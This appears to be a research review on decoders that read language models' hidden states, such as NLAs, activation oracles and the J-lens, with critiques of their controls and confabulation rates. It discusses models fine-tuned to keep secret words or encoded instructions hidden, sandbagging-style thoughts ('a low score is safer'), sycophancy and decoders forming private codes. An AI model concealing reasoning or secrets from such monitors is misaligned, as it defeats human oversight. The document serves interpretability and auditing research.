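Pepper and colleagues then tested whether the adapter could read bridge entities. They had filtered TwoHopFact for questions where Llama knew the bridge and answered correctly without written reasoning, which left 5,546 questions (12%), and they used 500 of these. To get immediate answers, they had told Llama to reply with only a name and shown it one example, a question about the capital of the country where a video game was made, with the answer "Ottawa".

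For each sampled question, they generated ten descriptions of the hidden state at each layer and token position. A question counted as a success if any description contained any alias of the bridge entity. They ran the untrained method the same way and compared both methods with the linear probes.

| Method | Bridge found at any layer or position | Bridge found at the best single layer |
|---|---|---|
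| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% | 73.0% |
| Linear probes | 85.6% | 67.0% |
| Adapter trained on labeled features | 66.4% | not given |
| Untrained self-interpretation | 56.4% | not given |

The labeled features in the third row are directions found in Llama by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into recurring parts. The adapter trained on them often just named the current input token, probably because many of its training labels described individual tokens. Pepper and colleagues suggest that reading a bridge resembles naming a Wikipedia topic more than labeling a feature. Plato is surely among the Wikipedia topics, so the bridges may be unusually easy targets for the first adapter.

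The trained adapter missed 45 bridges, compared with 218 for the untrained method, which succeeded on only two questions where the trained adapter failed. The trained adapter's advantage over the probes was smaller, at 27 questions out of 500, but one adapter served all 32 layers, whereas each layer needed its own probe.

### What 91% means

The 91% is the share of questions for which the bridge's name appeared at least once in any of the question's descriptions. The experiment produced 3.2 million descriptions, or 6,400 per question, based on 20 token positions. A shorter prompt of 15 tokens has 15 × 32 = 480 hidden states. Ten descriptions of each make 4,800, and a single "Plato" in any of them would count as a success.

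When a method found the bridge for a question, usually more than one description named it. On the 280 questions where both methods found the bridge, 4.26% of the trained adapter's descriptions named it, compared with 0.38% for the untrained method. At the trained adapter's rate, about 204 of the 4,800 descriptions for our 15-token prompt would name the bridge. The paper gives no separate rate for the 175 questions that only the trained adapter solved, which were presumably harder.

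With so many attempts, even rare accidents add up. If a description mentions a certain name by chance with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in N independent descriptions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1/2,000 and N = 4,800, this is 91%, so a decoder that produced the right name by accident in one description out of 2,000 would match the headline result. This is only a rough guide because descriptions of neighboring hidden states aren't independent, but it shows that a single mention is weak evidence.

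I don't think chance explains most of the result. A rate of 4.26% is 85 times higher than 1/2,000, and I can't see why Llama would write "Plato" that often for an unrelated prompt. Chance is a more serious worry for common bridges such as Canada, the bridge in the video-game question, because some of 4,800 encyclopedic descriptions might well mention Canada whatever the prompt was about.

Other work scores bridges just as generously. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) inserts a hidden state into a prompt and counts a success if the known bridge appears anywhere in the text the model then generates. Yan and colleagues count the combinations of layer and position at which the J-lens ranks a known concept in its top ten. They call this count a recall rate, and Qwen3-8B averaged 16.58 such combinations on multi-hop prompts.

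### The missing controls

The main control in Pepper and colleagues' experiment is the comparison with the untrained method. It rules out that Llama, without training, would produce the bridge just as often from any hidden state placed in that prompt, but it doesn't rule out accidental mentions by the trained adapter, because training changed the kind of text Llama writes. The test with zeros shows what the adapter produces without information from a hidden state, but the paper doesn't use it to calculate how often a bridge would appear by accident.

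The position of the hits could have served as another control. Llama can't identify Plato before it reaches "Republic", so any "Plato" at an earlier token must be a false positive. But Pepper and colleagues lined up the questions by defining position 0 as the first token where detection passed 0.1%, so the low rates before that position in the paper's heatmaps are true by construction. Lining the questions up by the last token of the book title, or its equivalent, would have given a fair test.

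Two stronger controls are missing. The first would score each question's descriptions against the bridge of a different question, for example by searching the descriptions from the Plato prompt for "Tolstoy". The 3.2 million descriptions already exist, so this would need no new runs of the model. The second would feed the adapter shuffled hidden states, or states from unrelated text, and count how often the original bridge still appeared. Either would give a false-positive rate to compare with the 91%.

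Ni and Zou (2026) include a control of the first kind in *Silent Dissent*. Using questions mostly from TwoHopFact, they study whether models that give in to a wrong majority still represent the bridge behind their original answer. They apply the J-lens to the last token of the prompt and check whether a piece of the bridge's name ranks among the top 100 tokens. They then subtract the hit rate for a control bridge, taken from another question in the same category. They chose the layers to average over beforehand, using a separate set of facts.

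When the models answered alone on that separate set, the bridge scored 0.48 above the control for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and between 0.63 and 0.79 above it for three newer models. The bridge is therefore often readable at the last token even after subtracting a control, which is good evidence that decoders can find it. The figures are somewhat inflated because Ni and Zou used only categories in which the bridge was already readable. Those bridges were countries, cities and universities, and a planned test with people, such as Plato, did not go beyond a pilot.

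The control scored between 0.02 and 0.05 in the relevant layers of Qwen3.5-4B. That rate is harmless when an auditor checks one position at a few layers. But if the auditor counted a hit at any of 480 hidden states, a 2% rate would make a false hit almost certain, assuming the hidden states were independent. A wider search finds more true bridges but also more false ones, so a control has to search the same hidden states as the method.

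The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens depended on the model. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the two read the bridge entity about equally well when the model answered alone, with the J-lens scoring 0.82 and the logit lens 0.78. In Llama, when other participants in the conversation agreed with the model's answer, the J-lens scored 0.52 and the logit lens 0.07. But Ni and Zou had chosen the Llama layers partly because the J-lens did better there on other questions.

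Even a reading well above the control can mislead. When models adopted the majority's wrong answer, the J-lens also detected the bridge for that answer, even though nobody had mentioned that bridge. In most categories the wrong answer fitted many possible bridges, so Ni and Zou attribute the reading to association with the answer rather than to inference. Similarly, a reading of "Plato" at the end of our prompt could reflect its association with "Athens" rather than a step the model took to reach that answer.

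In Pepper and colleagues' method, the decoder could also infer "Plato" by itself, because the decoder is Llama and the filter keeps only questions for which Llama can identify the bridge entity.

### Finding the name without knowing it

An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't search 4,800 descriptions for "Plato" and has to recognize which of the names in them matters. Pepper and colleagues don't report how often other names came up or where the bridge would have ranked among them. "Socrates" could easily be a competing candidate, since he is the main speaker in *The Republic*.

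How noticeable "Plato" is depends on where the 204 mentions fall. If they were spread evenly over 480 hidden states, there would be less than one mention per ten descriptions, and the name would never dominate. If they all fell on 30 hidden states, 68% of the descriptions there would mention Plato, and anyone reading them would notice. The heatmaps suggest some concentration after the key token, but they average over all 500 questions, so they don't show how clear the signal is for a single question.

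In the same paper, Pepper and colleagues also tested discovery under better conditions. They compared each description generated for a held-out Wikipedia topic with about 50,000 topics and checked whether the closest match was the right one. With a larger adapter, which has a full matrix in place of α, the closest match was right for 82.9% of topics, using one description per topic. This counts as discovery because choosing the closest match doesn't depend on knowing the answer. However, those hidden states came from prompts about exactly one topic, with the average over all topics subtracted. In the middle of a two-hop question, the hidden state also holds information about the prompt's wording, the book, the task and perhaps the answer.

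An auditor could start by counting the names in the descriptions and removing those that appear in the prompt. The auditor could then run the decoder on unrelated prompts and keep only the names that are much more frequent in the original descriptions than in the new ones. This should remove most of the Russian composers. Names that first appear at a particular token and persist across neighboring layers deserve more attention than scattered ones, as do names that a second kind of decoder also finds. Nobody appears to have measured how often this procedure would identify the bridge in these 500 questions, although the existing descriptions would be enough to try most of it.

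The J-lens gives an auditor a similar amount to read, since ten tokens for each of 480 hidden states again makes 4,800 items. In Ni and Zou's preliminary tests on Qwen3.5-4B, the bridge didn't reach the top ten reliably enough at any layer to meet their criterion, so they widened the search to the top 100. If the bridge ranks 80th, an auditor who already has it in mind can check its rank, but anyone else would have to read 80 tokens to get to it.

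Nanda suspects that giving a language model the top ten J-lens tokens from every position would let it spot some hypotheses. His example is a model recognizing a prompt injection (instructions planted in the material it reads). Several related words might point to that idea, whereas a bridge entity is a single name that has to be distinguished from other names. Nanda also expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur.

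The order in which names become readable across layers doesn't show which one is the intermediate step either. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that on four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the last token in earlier layers than the first bridge was at the subject token. An auditor who assumed that the earliest readable name was the intermediate step could get the reasoning backwards, for example by taking "Athens" as the step that led to "Plato".

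### The other 88% of questions

The filter makes sense for measuring sensitivity, because if Llama hasn't learned who wrote *The Republic*, a failure to read "Plato" doesn't show a flaw in the decoder. But the filter also limits the 91% to questions on which Llama had the right fact and reached the right answer. The experiment gives no results for the other 40,049 questions in TwoHopFact.

Some of those would make useful negative tests. If Llama answers "Athens" but can't name the author when asked, it has probably taken a shortcut, and a trustworthy decoder shouldn't confidently report an author. In other cases Llama names the author correctly but gives the wrong city. Decoding the hidden states in these cases would show whether the bridge is just as readable when the second step fails. If it is, finding "Plato" reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

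An auditor might care most about questions where the model forms the wrong bridge entity. If Llama identifies Socrates as the author of *The Republic*, an accurate decoder should return "Socrates". The filter removes this question, and without the filter, the scoring would count the correct reading as a miss because the dataset lists Plato as the author. Testing such cases would require scoring the decoder against the name Llama gives when asked who wrote the book.

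## Decoders that describe a hidden state in sentences

A decoder that returns single words can express "Plato", but many of the conclusions an auditor looks for have no one-word name. "This test is staged, so a low score is safer" combines a belief with a reason for acting on it. The word list "test, fake, low, safe" fits that thought, but it also fits the thought that the test is real and a low score would look fake. Word lists also don't show who did what to whom. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which contain the same words but name different lenders.

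Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, argued that probes with numerical or single-token outputs capture only a limited range of behavior. They instead trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. Two kinds of decoder now produce sentences. An activation oracle answers a question about a hidden state, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state without being given a question.

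### How an NLA learns to describe hidden states

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA pairs two models, a verbalizer that turns a hidden state into text and a reconstructor that turns that text back into a hidden state. If the reconstructor can rebuild the original hidden state from the text alone, the text must carry information about it, and this test doesn't require anyone to know the right description in advance.

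Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the hidden state in place of one token, and writes a few short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from. It processes the snippets, and a learned linear map turns its own hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original hidden state.

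Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never had a middle-layer hidden state as an input. The researchers therefore cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
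2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes a description of a hidden state h, and the reconstructor turns it into an estimate ĥ. The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so training favors descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start helps to keep the text readable. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

Opus receives the text but not the hidden state, so the warm start trains the verbalizer to write what a capable reader would infer from the text, whether or not the model under study has inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

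The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state and E is the average over many texts. An NLA that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

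### What a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee

The FVE is a score for a whole description, so it doesn't tell an auditor which individual claims are right. Suppose a description of the hidden state at "Republic" mentions a trivia question, a famous book, ancient philosophy and Socrates. The reconstruction could be close even though the name should be Plato, because everything else is right and the two philosophers have a lot in common.

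Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can certify what a person learns from the descriptions. For example, a verbalizer could write "Socrates" whenever the hidden state encodes Plato, and "Plato" whenever it encodes Socrates. If the reconstructor reversed the swap, the reconstructions would be just as good, but anyone who took the descriptions at face value would misidentify which man the state encodes. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which something similar but milder happened. An NLA with a deliberately implausible warm start reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a normal one, although a judge found about ten times fewer of its claims plausible.

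Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the information doesn't seem to depend on exact phrasing or order. But a code that consistently replaced one name with another would survive translation. Denamganaï ran a better test on two released NLAs, checking whether an outside reconstructor could use the descriptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another NLA family did as well as the one trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer did better in some tests, which suggests that the two had developed some private conventions.

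*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a related test that flips a single claim in a description and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It reports cases where the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs on the LatentQA method. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, software adds each hidden state v to the oracle's own hidden state h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length:

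h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about a system prompt (hidden instructions such as "talk like a pirate") from hidden states in the conversation;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the place where the hidden states came from.

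They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal information. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never write it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. A second group of models, built on Llama-3.3-70B, follows encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59% on this group, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

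Taboo is an unusually clean test, so 21 percent is a stronger result than it may seem. The secret word appears nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle learned from the original Gemma, which wasn't trained on the secret, so the oracle could produce the word on its own only by a lucky guess. The encoded instructions are a less clean test because they are in the prompt, and an oracle could in principle recover and decode them itself.

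More specialized training doesn't necessarily help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the hidden states of secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for the concepts they should reveal.

### Confabulation and decoder inference

A confabulation is a fluent statement that a decoder makes without support from the hidden state. In decoder inference, the decoder recovers the prompt from the hidden state and works out the conclusion itself.

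Suppose Llama answers the Plato question from a memorized pairing of *The Republic* with Athens, and never represents Plato. Its hidden state at "Republic" still encodes the book's title. A verbalizer that started as a copy of Llama can recover the title from that state, then retrieve "Plato" from its own weights while it writes the description. The auditor reads "a question about Plato's Republic" and wrongly concludes that Llama identified the author on its way to the answer.

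| The decoder writes | The hidden state contains | Error | Does the prompt expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plato's Republic" | The book and Plato | None | – |
| "Plato's Republic" | Only the book | Decoder inference | No |
| "Plato's Symposium" | *The Republic* | Confabulation | Yes |
| "The model suspects a trick question" | No such suspicion | Confabulation | No |

Decoder inference is hard to catch because the decoder's statement is true. Plato did write *The Republic*, so checking that fact won't reveal the error. The error is the implied claim that the model under study had worked this out.

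Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives an example closer to auditing. A model might represent several clues about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds could combine the clues itself and report a conclusion that the model never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that an NLA's verbalizer could also, in principle, make inferences that go beyond the hidden state. They add that a description can't be traced to a particular part of the hidden state. A linear probe is less likely to err by inferring too much because it only adds up weighted numbers.

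### How often the descriptions are false

Claims about the text the model was reading are the easiest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from an NLA's descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

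Denamganaï's results fit this pattern. For 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, a language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A language model acting as judge ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description of a hidden state. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled descriptions and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. Judges using Qwen's descriptions or hidden states scored 58–74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. An auditor can therefore trust a description's general topic, such as ancient philosophy, more than its specific details, such as Plato.

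In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported that confabulation can also get worse with training. They retrained NLAs for three open models and had another language model split the descriptions into separate claims. An index that gives equal weight to unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Because the index includes writing defects, these correlations are weaker evidence about confabulation alone, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims also rose, by up to 11 percentage points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used different models and a different judge, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

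They trace part of the problem to the reward. Both h and the estimate have length 1, so the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach with description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the hidden states that fit z. Suppose h is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left average to zero. The best possible error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

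The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" is enough to show that the original was right, and the verbalizer earns a reward for it. The table compares this method with standard NLAs.

| Model | NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of text in such claims | Accuracy on questions about the source text |
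|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| | Standard, retrained | 83.7% | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 54.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| | Standard, retrained | 77.8% | 44.2% | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 33.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard, retrained | 81.3% | 41.5% | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 38.9% | 78.4% |

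Flow-NLA mostly stops the problem from growing, but most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward can favor false wording that helps predict the hidden state.

Lek and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the source text states or entails it, so the percentages are not rates of false readings. A strict judge would mark "the author is Plato" as unsupported because the prompt doesn't name him, even if the hidden state did encode Plato. The measure therefore penalizes the unwritten conclusions that an auditor most wants to see. The percentages are still evidence of unreliability, because they also count inventions such as a wrong name for a person in the text.

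Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried a more direct remedy in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. For the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward from a language model that checked the claims in each description against the text and its likely continuations. This substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, with phrases like "likely university setting" in place of a named college. The checker ignored any claim it couldn't verify, including claims about the model's inner state, so the method doesn't directly reward accurate claims about the model's plans or suspicions.

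### Text inversion

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the term text inversion for cases where a decoder reconstructs nearby text from a hidden state and answers from that text. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic, the decoder can output "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" without detecting any uncertainty. An auditor could learn as much by reading the transcript. Text inversion is also the first step in decoder inference, since a decoder that recovers "The Republic" needs only one more step to infer "Plato".

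Oracles are especially prone to this because about 600,000 of their million training examples involve nearby words. NLA training also rewards it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for finished NLAs, although for different models. A respectable score is therefore possible without any description of how the model interpreted the text.

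Jakkli and colleagues designed three tests in which recovering the text wouldn't help. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same work, gives the details:

- **Arithmetic.** Before Qwen answered a problem, they asked the oracle which number was coming. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.
- **Sycophancy.** They asked whether Qwen's answer reflected a preference that the user had expressed. The oracle scored at most 0.60 on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe scored 0.77, though on the same examples it had learned from.
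- **Missing information.** They removed a necessary fact from some problems and compared hidden states at identical words, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of 54 cases.

The missing-information test comes closest to isolating the problem, because the nearby words are the same and only the context differs. But it doesn't show that the hidden states at those few words encoded the model's confusion, so the oracle may have had no confusion to decode.

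In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), a later paper that Nanda also co-wrote, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that the near-chance sycophancy result is largely a calibration problem. Their Qwen oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, which gave 50% accuracy, but its preference for "Yes" over "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Calibration can't fully explain the earlier result, because the 0.60 was already an AUC. It is still unclear how well oracles detect sycophancy, partly because the two tests used different Qwen models and different examples, and the earlier one compared only 10 prompts with the user's preference and 10 without.

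Bauer and colleagues also changed the training data. They split a chain of thought in two and had Claude write questions about the second half that were hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the first half's hidden states. This was the most effective of their changes, though they call the overall gains in capability marginal.

Jakkli and colleagues recommend rerunning every test without hidden states. In their study of topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did as well or better without them, because the facts were already in its memory. This control detects an oracle that answers purely from memory, but it wouldn't detect decoder inference in the Plato case, where the decoder needs the hidden state to identify the book before it can use its own memory.

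### Words that appear for every model

Pepper and colleagues' bridge-entity experiment did not count how often a decoder produces the right name for the wrong input. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did so for Taboo models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They ran the same prompt through a secret-keeping model and its original version, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. They then counted how often the descriptions for each model mentioned each of the 20 secret words, so that each model's word served as a control for the other 19 models.

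For most models, the NLA mentioned the model's secret word considerably more often than it mentioned that word for other models. The main exception was "book". With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in at least one of four descriptions in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word. "Song" was also too common, though less so.

A mention of "book" is therefore weak evidence. Even if the word appeared every time the secret was "book", a mention would multiply the odds by only 1/0.4 = 2.5. Blasi Núñez and colleagues later trained the NLA to name secret words and tested it on seven new models. The average rate for the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. At those rates, a mention multiplies the odds by about 18 or more. But after training, the NLA also named "snow" in up to 12.6% of cases for some models with a different secret word. A single false-positive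 rate for a decoder would hide these differences, so an auditor needs one for each important word.

The subtraction also makes this good evidence that NLAs can read something beyond the text. Both models process the same prompt, so recovering the prompt can't reveal the secret. The NLA was also not trained on the secret.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of these decoders have three main replies. The first is that repetition helps identify reliable claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer comes with no measure of confidence, so agreement between repeated answers is a useful check. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a Taboo word ten times and accepted the answer only if at least eight agreed.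 Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed, so the filter discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct answers.

Checking whether a description repeats filters out random errors but not systematic ones. An oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem could be perfectly consistent. A decoder that infers "Plato" from "The Republic" will also tend to repeat that answer, because the title remains recoverable at later tokens and its author is always Plato. Comparing the descriptions with those for unrelated inputs or models would reveal that "10" or "book" is a habitual answer, but would not reveal that the decoder inferred "Plato" itself.

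The second reply is to check claims against the prompt, which the auditor already has. This is easy and removes obvious inventions, but the claims an auditor most needs to test are about the model, and those can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their accuracy results cover only claims about the input text. Denamganaï tested one fact about the model itself, whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe found this information in the hidden state, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

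The third reply is that an NLA has less information from which to guess an answer. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests its own answer, but an NLA receives no question, so a spontaneous mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw further inferences because it receives a single hidden state and not the whole conversation.

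The point about questions is convincing, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that invented answers were harder to recognize when the question had supplied the theme. The point about a single hidden state is weaker. Reading only one hidden state should make it harder to combine clues scattered across a long conversation, but the hidden state at "Republic" already contains the one clue the verbalizer needs to infer "Plato".

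Bazzani and Mossing offer some evidence that descriptions can do more than restate the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from an NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. Recovering the text alone can't explain this, but the verbalizer may have combined stylistic clues into a judgement that Qwen had never made, as in the example of the Irish user.

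To rule out the possibility that the decoder inferred a conclusion itself, researchers need conclusions that the model can reach and the decoder can't. Karvonen and colleagues come close to this with oracles that recovered biographical facts that had been fine-tuned into a model and appeared nowhere in the input. To apply the same idea to two-hop questions, researchers could teach a model that an invented author wrote an invented book and was born in a certain city, while using a decoder trained only on the original model. If the decoder then named the author while the model answered a question about where the book's author was born, the name could hardly have come from the decoder's own knowledge.

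## From named entities to richer inferences

Most of the evidence that decoders can recover unwritten steps comes from names like "Plato". Premise 4 is that the same methods also work on the conclusions an auditor is after. That isn't obvious, because a bridge entity is an unusually easy target:

- It has a name. A judgement such as "this test is staged, so a low score is safer" doesn't.
- The name is often only one or two tokens long, which suits lenses that rank single tokens.
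- The researchers know it in advance and can search a decoder's output for it.
- The prompt strongly suggests it. Only one person wrote *The Republic*, whereas a model could respond to the same task with many different plans.
- There is only one. A calculation can have many steps, and a model may weigh several options at each.

Researchers have relaxed each of these conditions, but usually only one or two at a time, and decoding mostly still works when they do. It does much worse in a test on competition mathematics that relaxes nearly all of them at once.

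### More than one step

The simplest change is to lengthen the chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They made up 500 people and linked them at random through 20 relations, so the models couldn't rely on pairings learned from ordinary text. The models were trained on all the individual facts but only some of the questions, then tested on questions they had not seen.

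The models learned to answer, but they needed about 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three and two million for four. The increase was mainly due to the number of ways to combine relations, which rises from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains too.

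To see how the four-hop model worked, they trained a linear probe for each person in the chain. The probes could identify all four people (the three bridges and the answer) only at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Then they replaced the hidden state at that token with one from a question that differed in a single person. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3, and the later people mattered in deeper layers. So this model looks up one person after another, as the two-hop picture would predict.

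Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers L must grow with the number of hops k, if the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person the question starts from:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

In this bound, p is the number of bits per number, d is the length of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The bound holds for the hardest sets of relations, and it is extremely loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula wouldn't require a second layer for any chain in this experiment. The experiment itself is better evidence that each hop uses up layers.

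These chains are longer, but every link is still a name from a known list, and the probes were trained on labeled examples. In arithmetic, the intermediate steps are numbers instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which the model correctly answers with 49. On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the values 21, 42 and 49 are absent from the J-lens through roughly the first third of the network and then climb together. They separate around layer 71, with 21 reaching the top rank first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, confirmed that the model uses the values at those depths.

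In another version, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed the intermediate result, "nine", and then, in later layers, the answer, "seven".

Results for numbers aren't always this good. The same paper swapped the J-lens directions of countries, months, animals and number words to test whether the model's answers changed to match. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them doesn't match the lens's directions for the corresponding words.

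A model can also use a number that the J-lens does not show. When Sonnet continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers instead asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The lens showed the count only when the model needed it for an explicit answer. A model always needs the bridge entity to answer a two-hop question, which may be another reason the entity is easy to find.

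### Plans

A plan is less closely tied to the prompt than a fact, because the model has to choose it. The J-lens paper's example is a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet writes "Prepared to face the coming fight." Before Sonnet has written any of the second line, the lens shows "fight". Many other words rhyme with "night", so a reader couldn't be sure of this one from the first line alone.

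To test whether the planned word affected the words before it, the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside the model. The line then ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

Still, this is close to a best case for the J-lens, because a rhyme word is a single token that the model is about to output. The model might never write down a plan that would worry an auditor.

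Another experiment in the paper comes a little closer to that. The model saw a history of choices between A and B that ended with A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, asked it to consider repeating or switching its choice, and required a one-letter answer. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these representations between the two cases flipped the answer in both directions. The model never wrote its strategy, but the prompt had named both options, so an auditor would have had only two candidates to look for.

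It is also unclear how far these results extend to other models, since Nanda's team could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic findings in Qwen. For now, the best evidence that plans and sums can be decoded comes from one company's models.

### Situations that change

Many facts that matter to an agent, such as which files it has edited or who can see its work, change in the middle of a prompt, unlike Plato's authorship of *The Republic*. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) studied a simple version of this with short synthetic stories. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and then walks to the garden, the football is in the garden, although no sentence states this. The task was to decode each object's location after every sentence from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

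A linear probe trained directly on object locations was right 42.0% of the time and never got a whole story right. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% and got 82.8% of stories entirely right. It first decoded where each person was (P) and who held each object (H), keeping track of both from sentence to sentence. It then worked out each object's location O after sentence t with a fixed rule:

- if someone holds the object, Oₜ = the location Pₜ of its holder Hₜ;
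- if nobody holds it, Oₜ = Oₜ₋₁.

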